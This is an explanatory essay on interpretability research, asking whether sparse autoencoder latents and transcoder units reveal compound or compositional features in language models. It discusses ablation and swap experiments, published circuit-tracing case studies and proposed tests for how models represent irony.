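The first premise is true of SAEs by design. For the second, the post describes a layer of ten neurons whose weighted sum approximates x². The next layer reads only that sum, which is one direction out of ten. The other nine are by-products, but they also vary with x, so an SAE is trained to describe them too. They may look meaningful because they are active whenever the network computes x².

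Colours and shapes illustrate the third premise, because an SAE may learn compound latents even if later layers read colour and shape separately. The opposite error is also possible. Suppose there are two groups of nine properties, and each input has three from each group. With one latent per property, the SAE needs 18 latents, of which six are active on each input. With one latent per pair of properties, one from each group, it needs 81, of which nine are active. The dictionary of separate properties is sparser, so an SAE would probably learn it even if later layers read the pairs. An SAE that finds only the parts is therefore not good evidence that the network composes them.

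The three neurons above support the fourth premise. Two networks could have identical activations at one layer, while the next layer uses the parts in one network and the whole in the other. No analysis of the earlier layer alone could distinguish the networks.

The post suggests looking for the features that give the causal graph of the whole model the fewest connections. With three colours and three shapes, suppose five later units use colour and another five use shape. Separate colour and shape features need 3 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 30 connections. Nine compound features need 90, because each one connects to all ten units. If there were instead nine later units that each responded to a single combination, compound features would need nine connections and separate ones would need 18.

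Most of the post's examples are hypothetical, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. One real example is that SAEs on GPT-2 Small split a token's position in the text, which the model represents along a curve, into many latents.

### Replies to the argument

Researchers can check whether a model uses a direction by steering with it or removing it. This is a good way to rule out directions that later layers ignore. But a compound latent also passes this test, as the two-dimensional example showed, so researchers can't use it to determine whether later layers use the whole or its parts.

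Describing a network in terms of parts or wholes leads to different predictions about new combinations, such as a red hexagon when all earlier red things were squares or circles. If later layers use red separately, the hexagon should have the same colour effects as other red things, whereas the compound features "red square" and "red circle" give no prediction about it. Another commenter thinks the difference hardly matters, because when everything red is either a square or a circle, "red" has the same effect on a later unit as the two compound features taken together. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain outputs on familiar inputs.

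A third commenter points out that SAEs sometimes find groups of latents that seem to work compositionally, particularly when the features form a hierarchy. So SAEs don't always return compounds, which the post's writers accept. The commenter adds that it is unclear how these groups relate to the model's own encoding, and that the approach probably works in only a few cases. Absorption also occurs in hierarchies, so a group that looks compositional may still be missing the general latent on some inputs.

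In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten neurons always points along the direction that the next layer reads, so the gradients reveal that direction even though the activations don't. This supports the post's conclusion that a decomposition needs information about later computation. The post acknowledges that it has no conclusive argument against methods that start from activations.

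Bushnaq claims in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. In the three-neuron example, a later layer can respond specifically to blue squares even if the earlier activation is just the sum of blue and square. Later layers could therefore read "blue square" as a feature even though the activation contains no separate feature for it.

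### Removing the whole or the parts

A more careful ablation can separate the two possibilities. The researcher first needs directions for blue and square, estimated from inputs with only one of the properties, and a candidate direction for the combination. The part of the candidate that lies in the plane of blue and square has to go, because otherwise removing the candidate would also weaken the parts. The test then has these steps:

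1. Choose a behaviour that depends on the combination, such as predicting a word that is likely only after "blue square".
2. Remove the remaining combination direction on blue squares, which changes (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0), and record whether the behaviour survives.
3. Restore it, remove the blue and square directions instead, which gives (0, 0, 1), and record the result again.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same length, to check that the damage is not just due to disturbing the activation.

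| Whole removed, parts kept | Parts removed, whole kept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives | Later layers use the whole |
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails | Later layers use the parts |
| Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails | Later layers need both |
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives | Either is enough, or the information takes another route |

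The test is also useful for behaviours that depend on only one part, such as naming the colour. If the network can still name the colour after the parts are removed, it can read blue from the combination. Ablating the latent for "short" was a version of step 2, and the model could still name the first letter because the S direction remained.

The behaviour might survive step 2 even if the network normally uses the whole, because a later layer could rebuild the combination from its parts. Removing the combination at every later layer would help to rule this out. A threshold could also make the behaviour fail in both steps. A neuron that fires only when the three coordinates add up to more than 2.5 stops firing in both cases, although it doesn't treat the combination differently from the parts.

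The activation (0, 0, 1) also never occurs naturally, so the network may fail simply because the activation is unusual. Swapping one concept for another is often more informative than removing one, because if the output changes to suit the new concept, unusual activations are a less likely explanation.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used swaps of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They first trained a transcoder with 30 million units across all layers. A transcoder resembles an SAE but reproduces what a model's neurons compute instead of rebuilding an activation. They used it to trace which units affect which others on a particular prompt, then tested their findings by intervening in the original model.

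Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". The team found a path from units for Dallas to units for Texas. Units for "capital" activated units that favour naming a capital city, which together with the Texas units activated units that favour the word "Austin".

Inhibiting the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but hardly affected the units for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the units for naming a capital led the model to give answers that were not capitals. The two parts of the question therefore had separate effects on the answer.

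The team then replaced the Texas units with the California units from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the model had memorised a link from this question to "Austin", the swap should have made little difference. This is good evidence that the model composes its answer in steps, first identifying the state and then, in later layers, combining it with the request for a capital.

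Some connections also run directly from the Dallas units to "Austin", without passing through the Texas units. They may reflect a general association between the two cities rather than a memorised answer to this question. Either way, evidence that a model composes an answer doesn't rule out a more direct route to the same answer.

### Why the team grouped units by hand

The transcoder in this analysis had several Texas units, including one that fires on text about the state's law and government. Lindsey and colleagues manually grouped units with related meanings and similar roles, and treated each group as one step. They chose the groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

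Grouping makes the account easier to read, but it doesn't show whether the network has separate features for narrower concepts. The network may have one Texas feature that the transcoder split, or it may have a dedicated feature for Texas law. In either case, replacing the whole group would probably change the answer to "Sacramento". The experiment supports the separation between "Texas" and "capital", but it provides little evidence about whether "Texas law" has its own feature.

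Comparing units that share a part would be more informative. If the Texas law unit has the same effect on "Austin" as other Texas units, and the same effect on legal terms as other law units, later layers would seem to use its two parts separately. An effect that neither kind of unit normally has would be better evidence for a dedicated feature.

### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

Later layers seem to use the whole in a medical example from the same study. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and slightly abnormal liver tests. When prompted for one more symptom to ask about, the model suggests visual disturbances. These are a sign of preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention.

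The units for pregnancy and blood pressure were the strongest inputs to a group of units for preeclampsia. The preeclampsia units then activated units for its symptoms. When the team inhibited the preeclampsia units, the symptom units became inactive and the model's question changed to one about decreased appetite, which fits its other candidate diagnosis, a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

The patient's symptoms were still in the prompt, so this intervention resembles removing the whole while keeping the parts. The match is inexact because the team set the units to negative multiples of their usual values, which pushes against the diagnosis as well as removing it. The result is still good evidence that later layers use an intermediate representation of preeclampsia rather than only the separate symptoms.

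Preeclampsia has its own name and appears in many medical texts, so the model was likely to learn a feature for it. Some of the units in the group fire most strongly on the word itself. As with an idiom, the model seems to recognise a pattern and then activate a representation it also uses elsewhere. The example is much weaker evidence about unnamed combinations, such as blue squares.

### Adding 36 and 59

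Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses units dedicated to specific combinations as part of a larger composed calculation. Lindsey and colleagues found that it adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, using "near 36 plus near 60" to get "near 92". The other works out the last digit. In this path, a unit that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates other units for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

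Computing the last digit of a sum requires a nonlinear step, for the same reason that a linear readout of summed colours and shapes cannot pick out only black circles and white triangles. 6 + 9 and 1 + 4 both end in 5, but the same four digits paired as 6 + 4 and 1 + 9 give sums that end in 0.

Having a unit for each pair of digits solves this problem and takes only 55 units if order doesn't matter, whereas there are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The model can therefore use dedicated units for the digit pairs and composition for the larger problem. This illustrates the argument that networks may have dedicated features for pairs even though they must compose longer descriptions.

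The same 6-and-9 unit fires in contexts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Suppressing the unit changed the model's prediction. Replacing it with the unit for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of two such numbers does.

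Units of this kind can also contribute to an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the units for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also supply the 9 it needs to reach 27. Several later computations can therefore use the output of one combination.

It is less clear that later layers use the pair itself. The units for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both lead to a sum ending in 5, and the rest of the calculation may need only that digit. The evidence that the model has a mechanism specific to 6 and 9 is stronger than the evidence that later layers distinguish this pair from others with the same result. Transcoder training also favours few active units, so a single unit may stand for a computation that the model spreads over many neurons.

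Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as successes. The cases show that a model can work in these ways, but we can't infer from them how common each way is.

### Skipping the middle step

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) compared 18 tasks that each combine two steps. One task is to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, and another is to find a film's director and then the director's birth year. Most of the analysis used Llama 3 3B. The model saw ten worked examples and then answered a new case without writing down the intermediate result.

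They looked for that result inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers to show what tokens those activations would predict. An intermediate result's score was 1 divided by its rank among all tokens, so a result ranked tenth scored 1/10. They took the highest score across layers as a measure of how strongly the model represented the result.

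The antonym clearly appeared before the Spanish word, but the director did not appear before the birth year, even when the model answered correctly. Similar tasks could also give different patterns, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result versus adding 100 and doubling. Across all the examples analysed, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result was usually either almost invisible or quite prominent.

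The best predictor of the intermediate result's strength was how well a single fixed vector could take the model from the input to the final answer. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted this vector on 100 examples, using the input's initial vector and the answer's vector in the output matrix, then measured its accuracy on other examples. The better the fixed vector worked, the weaker the intermediate result tended to be. The r² was 0.65 across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers, and between 0.61 and 0.75 in four other models.

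They suggest that models go directly to the answer when training has already given the combined relationship a simple form, and compose when it has not. Part of the pattern may also arise because some tasks have very similar answers. Birth years, for example, may have similar output vectors, so one fixed vector could be close to most of them without capturing much about individual films. The correlation was also weaker, with an r² of 0.30, when they used a different method to decode the activations.

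Direct processing also differs from having a dedicated feature for each combination. The same vector applies to every input in a task, so it amounts to a general rule for the combined function, such as "film to director's birth year". The model could apply this rule to a new film without a direction specific to that film and its director's birth year.

The logit lens detects only information that the output matrix can read, so an intermediate result may be present even when the lens doesn't show it. To test whether later computation used the results that were visible, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied activations between tasks with the same first step. For example, they took an activation from a run in which the model gave the German antonym of one word, and inserted it while the model was finding the Spanish antonym of another. If the activation carried the antonym separately from the language,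 the model should give the first word's antonym in Spanish.

The results partly matched this prediction. Across the antonym tasks, the original answer became much less likely. On their measure, the new antonym rose by 0.20 in the expected language, but by 0.24 in the language of the run that supplied the activation. The activation therefore seems to contain the antonym in a form that later layers can translate, along with information about the other language or the finished answer. The effects were smaller when the intermediate result had been weak.

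Models often failed to combine two steps even when they could do each one separately. Llama 3 3B failed on 20–100% of such examples, depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. Accuracy was only weakly related to how strongly the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.22 across tasks), so direct processing is not simply a sign of failure.

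### What SAE latents do to later layers

Researchers can also use the weights to predict what a latent affects. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared latents' decoder directions with the output matrix to see which tokens each latent makes more likely. They also compared the directions with the weights of the next layer's attention heads to see whether a latent can change what a token attends to or how much attention the token receives.

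In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of latents favoured a clear group of related tokens, though this share depends on thresholds Liu and Deng chose. They ablated samples of these latents in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with a similar latent that had no clear group of tokens. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the latent with a clear group changed the score of its main token more than ablating the comparison latent did. Other latents mainly affected attention. When the weights indicated that a latent focused attention on a few targets, ablating it typically had at least 43 times as much effect on attention as ablating a comparison latent.

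A latent can therefore matter to later layers without corresponding to any recognisable word. But a strong effect doesn't show that those layers use the latent as a unit. An attention head forms its query by multiplying the activation by a matrix, apart from a normalisation step, so its response to blue plus square is the sum of its responses to blue and to square. If the head responds strongly to blue, it will also respond to a compound "blue square" latent. Researchers would have to remove the blue and square components from the latent's direction and repeat the comparison to find a response to the combination itself.

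Ablation results can also depend on the dictionary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to just one word and its variants. These are a simple test case because removing the latent should make its word less likely. In 178 of the 208 model layers and SAEs they tested, removing the latent reduced the word's probability significantly more than removing a comparison latent did.

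The other latents in the dictionary sometimes compensated for the ablated one. Cho and colleagues checked whether the word's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value after the ablation. It did for 96–98% of latents in LlamaScope SAEs, but for only 62–71% in Gemma Scope SAEs for the two Gemma-2 models. The collections cover different language models, which could explain some of this gap. But SAEs trained in different ways on the same Gemma models also differed in how much their latents affected later layers.

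A failed ablation is hard to interpret because a dictionary may divide a feature such as "blue square" among several latents. Removing one of them may then have little effect even though later layers use the whole feature. Ablating the feature's direction, together with any latents that overlap with it, would be a better test. Cho and colleagues left latents for combinations of concepts to future work.

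### Looking for units in the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts that carry out different computations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes this as a way to find the network's mechanisms without first decomposing its activations into latents, and Apollo Research was working on such a method when the post appeared. The weights contain everything the network can compute, but they are harder to analyse than activations because there are many more of them.

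In principle, this approach could reduce the problem of feature splitting. An SAE can replace "blue" with "blue square" and "blue circle" because it can add new latents. If a method must instead divide a fixed set of weights into parts that add up to the original, splitting the weights that read blue into two halves doesn't make the description sparser, because every blue input still needs both halves. But the output weights of a neuron that computes max(0, blue + square − 1) have an effect only on blue squares, so they could form a separate part under a method that favours parts few inputs need.

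Finding such a part would be evidence of a mechanism specific to the combination, but not of a separate direction for it. Researchers would still need activations on real inputs to find out what each part is for. One commenter on the post points out that the same weights could distinguish harmless categories on one set of inputs and dangerous ones on another.

A method also has to measure which parts matter on each input, which is difficult in practice. One commenter on the post reports that gradient-based estimates of this were "very brittle" when their weight-decomposition project tried to make them sparse.

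## Irony and other abstract concepts

To remove or swap the parts of a concept, a researcher has to know what they are. The parts are undisputed for "blue square" or for "walk" as a verb, but they are harder to identify for abstract concepts such as irony. If a train is two hours late and a passenger says, "Great service, as always," the wording is positive, the situation is bad, and the speaker doesn't mean the words. These seem to be the parts of irony, but theorists disagree about whether they are the right ones. The words alone also don't mark the remark as ironic, because they would be sincere praise if the train had been on time.

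No published experiment appears to test directly whether a language model has a dedicated feature for irony or composes it from simpler features. The closest evidence comes from work on abstract SAE latents and on emotions.

### Abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues list sarcasm among the abstract concepts in their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, but the latent they present is narrower. They label it "sarcastic praise", and its top-activating examples mock people for their supposed intelligence, as in a line about a brain so big that it sticks out of the listener's ears.

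These examples are the main evidence for the label. The steering experiment shown in detail used a neighbouring latent, for sycophantic praise. When that latent was set to five times its highest observed value, the model called a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius. This result supports the label "sycophantic praise" but provides no evidence about sarcasm.

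The team checked a latent for errors in code much more thoroughly. They first noticed it firing on a misspelled variable name in Python. It also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not in ordinary English, so it was not a general typo detector. It fired on division by zero too, so it was not limited to typos. When the team held it at a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they held it at a strongly negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. They still suspected that other latents represent other kinds of code error.

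Similar checks for sarcastic praise would include sincere compliments in the same wording, sarcastic remarks without any praise, and flattering lies.

Another latent tracks a property that no particular word marks. It fires on the name of a function, such as "bar", if the function adds numbers, but not if it multiplies them. It also fires when "bar" adds numbers only by calling another function. Holding it at a high value made the model answer 3, the sum, for a function that multiplied 1 by 2. This makes it plausible that an irony feature could exist without depending on particular words, but this latent could itself be a compound.

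Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text on which each of four simpler latents fired matched the latent's label. This measures specificity, or how often the concept is present when the latent fires. The team found it difficult to quantify sensitivity, or how often the latent fires when the concept is present, and they note that this gets harder for more abstract concepts. Sensitivity matters a great deal for irony, because a latent that fires only on sarcastic praise could be perfectly specific to irony and still miss most ironic text.

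### What a latent labelled "irony" could be

A latent labelled "irony" might be a compound of the directions for positive wording, a bad situation and insincerity. Like the "blue square" latent, it could then pass the usual checks, including top-activating examples and steering, even though the network had no dedicated feature for irony.

Templeton and colleagues looked at the latents around one for inner conflict. They found a region for balancing trade-offs close to one for opposing principles and legal conflict, while emotional struggle and guilt were further away. This layout would appear if each of these finer concepts had its own feature, but it would also appear if the network represented them as sums such as "conflict" + "law" and "conflict" + "guilt".

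The label may also be more abstract than what the latent responds to. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inspected 200 random latents from an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B and their labels on Neuronpedia, a public database of latents. For 155 latents, the top examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label. In another SAE for the same model, a latent labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" consistently fired most strongly on the word "forever". An "irony" latent could similarly be responding to the word "ironically".

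One latent in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has a label that describes positive but insincere replies, such as "I'm fine". It was among the latents that fired most strongly when a user asked the model questions like "How are you doing?" The model had not yet replied, so the latent may track the kind of question, or the reply that usually follows, rather than insincerity itself.

A model may have an irony feature even if no latent has that label. The dictionary may be too small or too sparse, or narrower latents may have absorbed the general one. A concept's frequency helps predict whether it gets its own latent, but Templeton and colleagues estimated frequency by searching text for the concept's name. That works for chemical elements but would undercount irony, because most ironic remarks don't contain the word "irony".

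### Emotions as sums and as directions

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) was an early attempt to decompose abstract concepts. It describes tools for working out how CLIP builds up concepts and applies them to the model's emotion neurons, expressing emotion concepts as weighted sums of simpler neurons. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes CLIP's highest layers as organising images into "a loose semantic collection of ideas".

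This fits additive composition, but a method that writes every emotion as a sum will find one whether or not the network also has a dedicated feature for that emotion. The important questions are how much of the emotion's direction the sum leaves unexplained and whether later layers use that remainder.

More recent work has looked for emotion directions in language models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* reports that these directions are spread across many neurons and layers, and that linear probes can separate each emotion from all the others. Its interventions shifted the emotion of text towards a chosen target in several languages, with the weakest effect in Hindi. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes moving activations along an axis from joy to anger. Three blinded raters agreed that the tone had changed as intended, but steering towards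 anger mostly produced garbled profanity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, also found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Successful probing and steering experiments are good evidence that emotions have directions that can affect a model's output. But these experiments would also succeed if the direction for jealousy, say, were just the sum of the directions for anger and desire.

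Relations between emotions may be more informative. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares six emotions as a group, because a single vector that works in another model doesn't show that the emotions are related in the same way there. If two emotions share an ingredient, their vectors should overlap similarly whether researchers extract them from text or from images. Such a stable overlap would be evidence of a shared ingredient, but each emotion could still have its own dedicated direction as well.

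An example from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that a model's later layers can use both an inferred emotion and the evidence for it. The prompt was a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two latents that contributed most to the answer "sad" rather than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness latent was active at "John feels", although the prompt never mentions sadness. The experiment doesn't show whether sadness itself has simpler parts.

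### From emotions to sarcasm

Most research on sarcasm has been about detecting it. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) divides the task among language-model agents that assess the literal meaning, the context, what people would normally expect and what the speaker intends. A fixed calculation then measures the discrepancies, and a small classifier decides whether the text is sarcastic. This procedure composes sarcasm explicitly, but people designed it, so it provides no evidence that a single model does the same internally. According to the paper, it is unclear what information single models rely on.

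*The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper on evaluating interpretability research, includes the task of determining whether a model has separate representations of the literal and intended meanings of a sarcastic remark. Finding both would not show whether the model also has a feature for the irony that connects them.

### Crossing wording with situation

A test of composition could use four short stories in which a train is either on time or two hours late, and a passenger then says either "Great service, as always" or "Terrible service, as always." The researcher records the activation at the last word, which is the same in all four. The situation has to come before the remark because a model that reads from left to right cannot use later text when it processes the remark.

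Let the first coordinate be 1 for positive wording, the second 1 for a good situation, and the third 1 for a dedicated feature. If the network also keeps the parts, the predictions are:

| Wording and situation | Usual reading | Additive composition | General irony feature | Sarcastic-praise feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, good | Sincere praise | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Positive, bad | Sarcastic praise | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
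| Negative, good | Mock complaint | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Negative, bad | Sincere complaint | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Under additive composition, the interaction component is zero. With a general irony feature, it accounts for 33% of the variation between the four cells. With a feature only for sarcastic praise, it accounts for 9%, the same share as in the mixed format for blue squares.

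However, the third coordinate could represent insincerity in general. A network that adds "positive wording", "bad situation" and "insincere" has no dedicated irony feature, but it would still produce an interaction here, because the speaker is insincere only when wording and situation conflict.

The researcher could separate these possibilities with more stories about the late train. In one, the passenger lies, praising the service to spare the conductor's feelings. In another, the passenger praises it by mistake, not having noticed the delay. Both stories combine positive wording with a bad situation. The researcher could also estimate a direction for insincerity from lies and one for mockery from open insults, then subtract both from the interaction. If the model has a dedicated irony feature, something should remain, and it should have roughly the same direction in stories about trains,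 food and weather.

Each kind of story would need many examples. Templeton and colleagues tried to steer Claude 3 Sonnet with directions calculated from one or two examples of a concept and a similar number of counterexamples. For five of seven concepts, including sycophancy and secrecy, these directions did not steer the model usefully, although the corresponding latents did. The researcher should also measure the interaction between wording and something irrelevant, such as the day of the week, because nonlinear layers can produce interactions unrelated to irony.

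### Does irony require a mismatch?

If irony is any mismatch between wording and situation, it is present when exactly one of "positive wording" and "good situation" is true. A linear readout cannot identify this from a plain sum, so the network needs a nonlinear step. Two neurons would be enough:

- max(0, positive wording − good situation), which fires on sarcastic praise
- max(0, good situation − positive wording), which fires on mock complaints

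Both could write to a shared irony direction or to an existing direction for insincerity. The mismatch account therefore implies a nonlinear mechanism, but not necessarily a dedicated irony feature.

Many tasks don't require a model to detect the mismatch between wording and situation. In the four stories, the passenger's real opinion always matches the situation, so a model can tell whether the passenger is pleased from the situation alone. A correct answer would therefore not show that the model represents irony.

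The argument is weaker if only sarcastic praise counts as irony. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025) cites a 2013 paper whose title describes sarcasm as a contrast between positive sentiment and a negative situation. That contrast is one cell of the table, and a linear readout can detect it from a weighted sum of the two features. With weights of 1 on positive wording and −1 on a good situation, the four totals from top to bottom are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates sarcastic praise from the other three cases. Whether the network needs a nonlinear step therefore depends partly on whether mock complaints also count as irony.

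Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's echoic account defines irony as echoing a thought, such as the railway's promise of great service, in order to dismiss it, rather than as a mismatch. This also covers remarks that are literally true, such as "I do love punctual trains" said on the platform after a long delay. The speaker means these words, so a test based on insincerity could miss the irony. On this account, a network might combine features for an echoed thought and a dismissive attitude, without needing to detect "exactly one" of anything. But it would also have to represent what the speaker is dismissing, because a plain sum of the features does not record whether it is the promise or, for example, the other passengers.

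In Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig's pretence account of irony, the speaker pretends to be someone who would say the words sincerely. In sarcastic praise, the pretended speaker is pleased and the real one is annoyed, while in a mock complaint the reverse is true. Adding a "pleased" feature to an "annoyed" feature gives the same sum in both cases, so the network also has to represent who holds which attitude. It could do this with a general rule for assigning attitudes to speakers, without a dedicated irony feature.

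### Adding two latents together

Later layers can sometimes turn a sum of two directions into one combined idea. Meng and colleagues added an SAE latent's decoder direction to Gemma 3 27B's activations at the end of a fixed prompt, and trained the model's later layers to output a short explanation of that latent. On latents not seen in training, the explanations agreed with the Neuronpedia labels in 52–81% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with less than 3% before training. The measure is lenient, since it also accepts closely associated concepts.

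They then added two directions at once, each at half strength:

h′ = h + 0.1 n v₁ + 0.1 n v₂

Here h is the original activation, v₁ and v₂ are the two decoder directions scaled to length 1, and n is the average length of the activations at those positions. Their published examples include:

| First latent | Second latent | Explanation of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Love and enthusiasm | Coffee | "love of coffee" |
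| Rivers | Overflowing | "river overflow" |
| Exhaustion | Deadlines | "deadlines and exhaustion" |

Each training example contained only one latent, so the model was not trained to describe pairs. Its later layers could apparently interpret the sum of two latents as a combined meaning, without a dedicated direction for "love of coffee". But Meng and colleagues selected the seven pairs they published and report no success rate. Their training also changed the later layers, so an ordinary model might not use such sums in the same way.

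The sum doesn't specify how the two concepts are related, so the model must have inferred the "of" from what is plausible. "River overflow" has an obvious reading too, but irony often has none. A sum of "affection" and "contempt" could describe someone who pretends to be affectionate out of contempt, or someone who pretends to feel contempt to tease a friend.

The same method could test irony by adding together directions for praise and insincerity. If the model described the sum as "sarcastic praise", this would show that its later layers can build the concept from its parts. It would also mean that the same description of a single latent is poor evidence of a dedicated feature, because a compound latent could produce it too.
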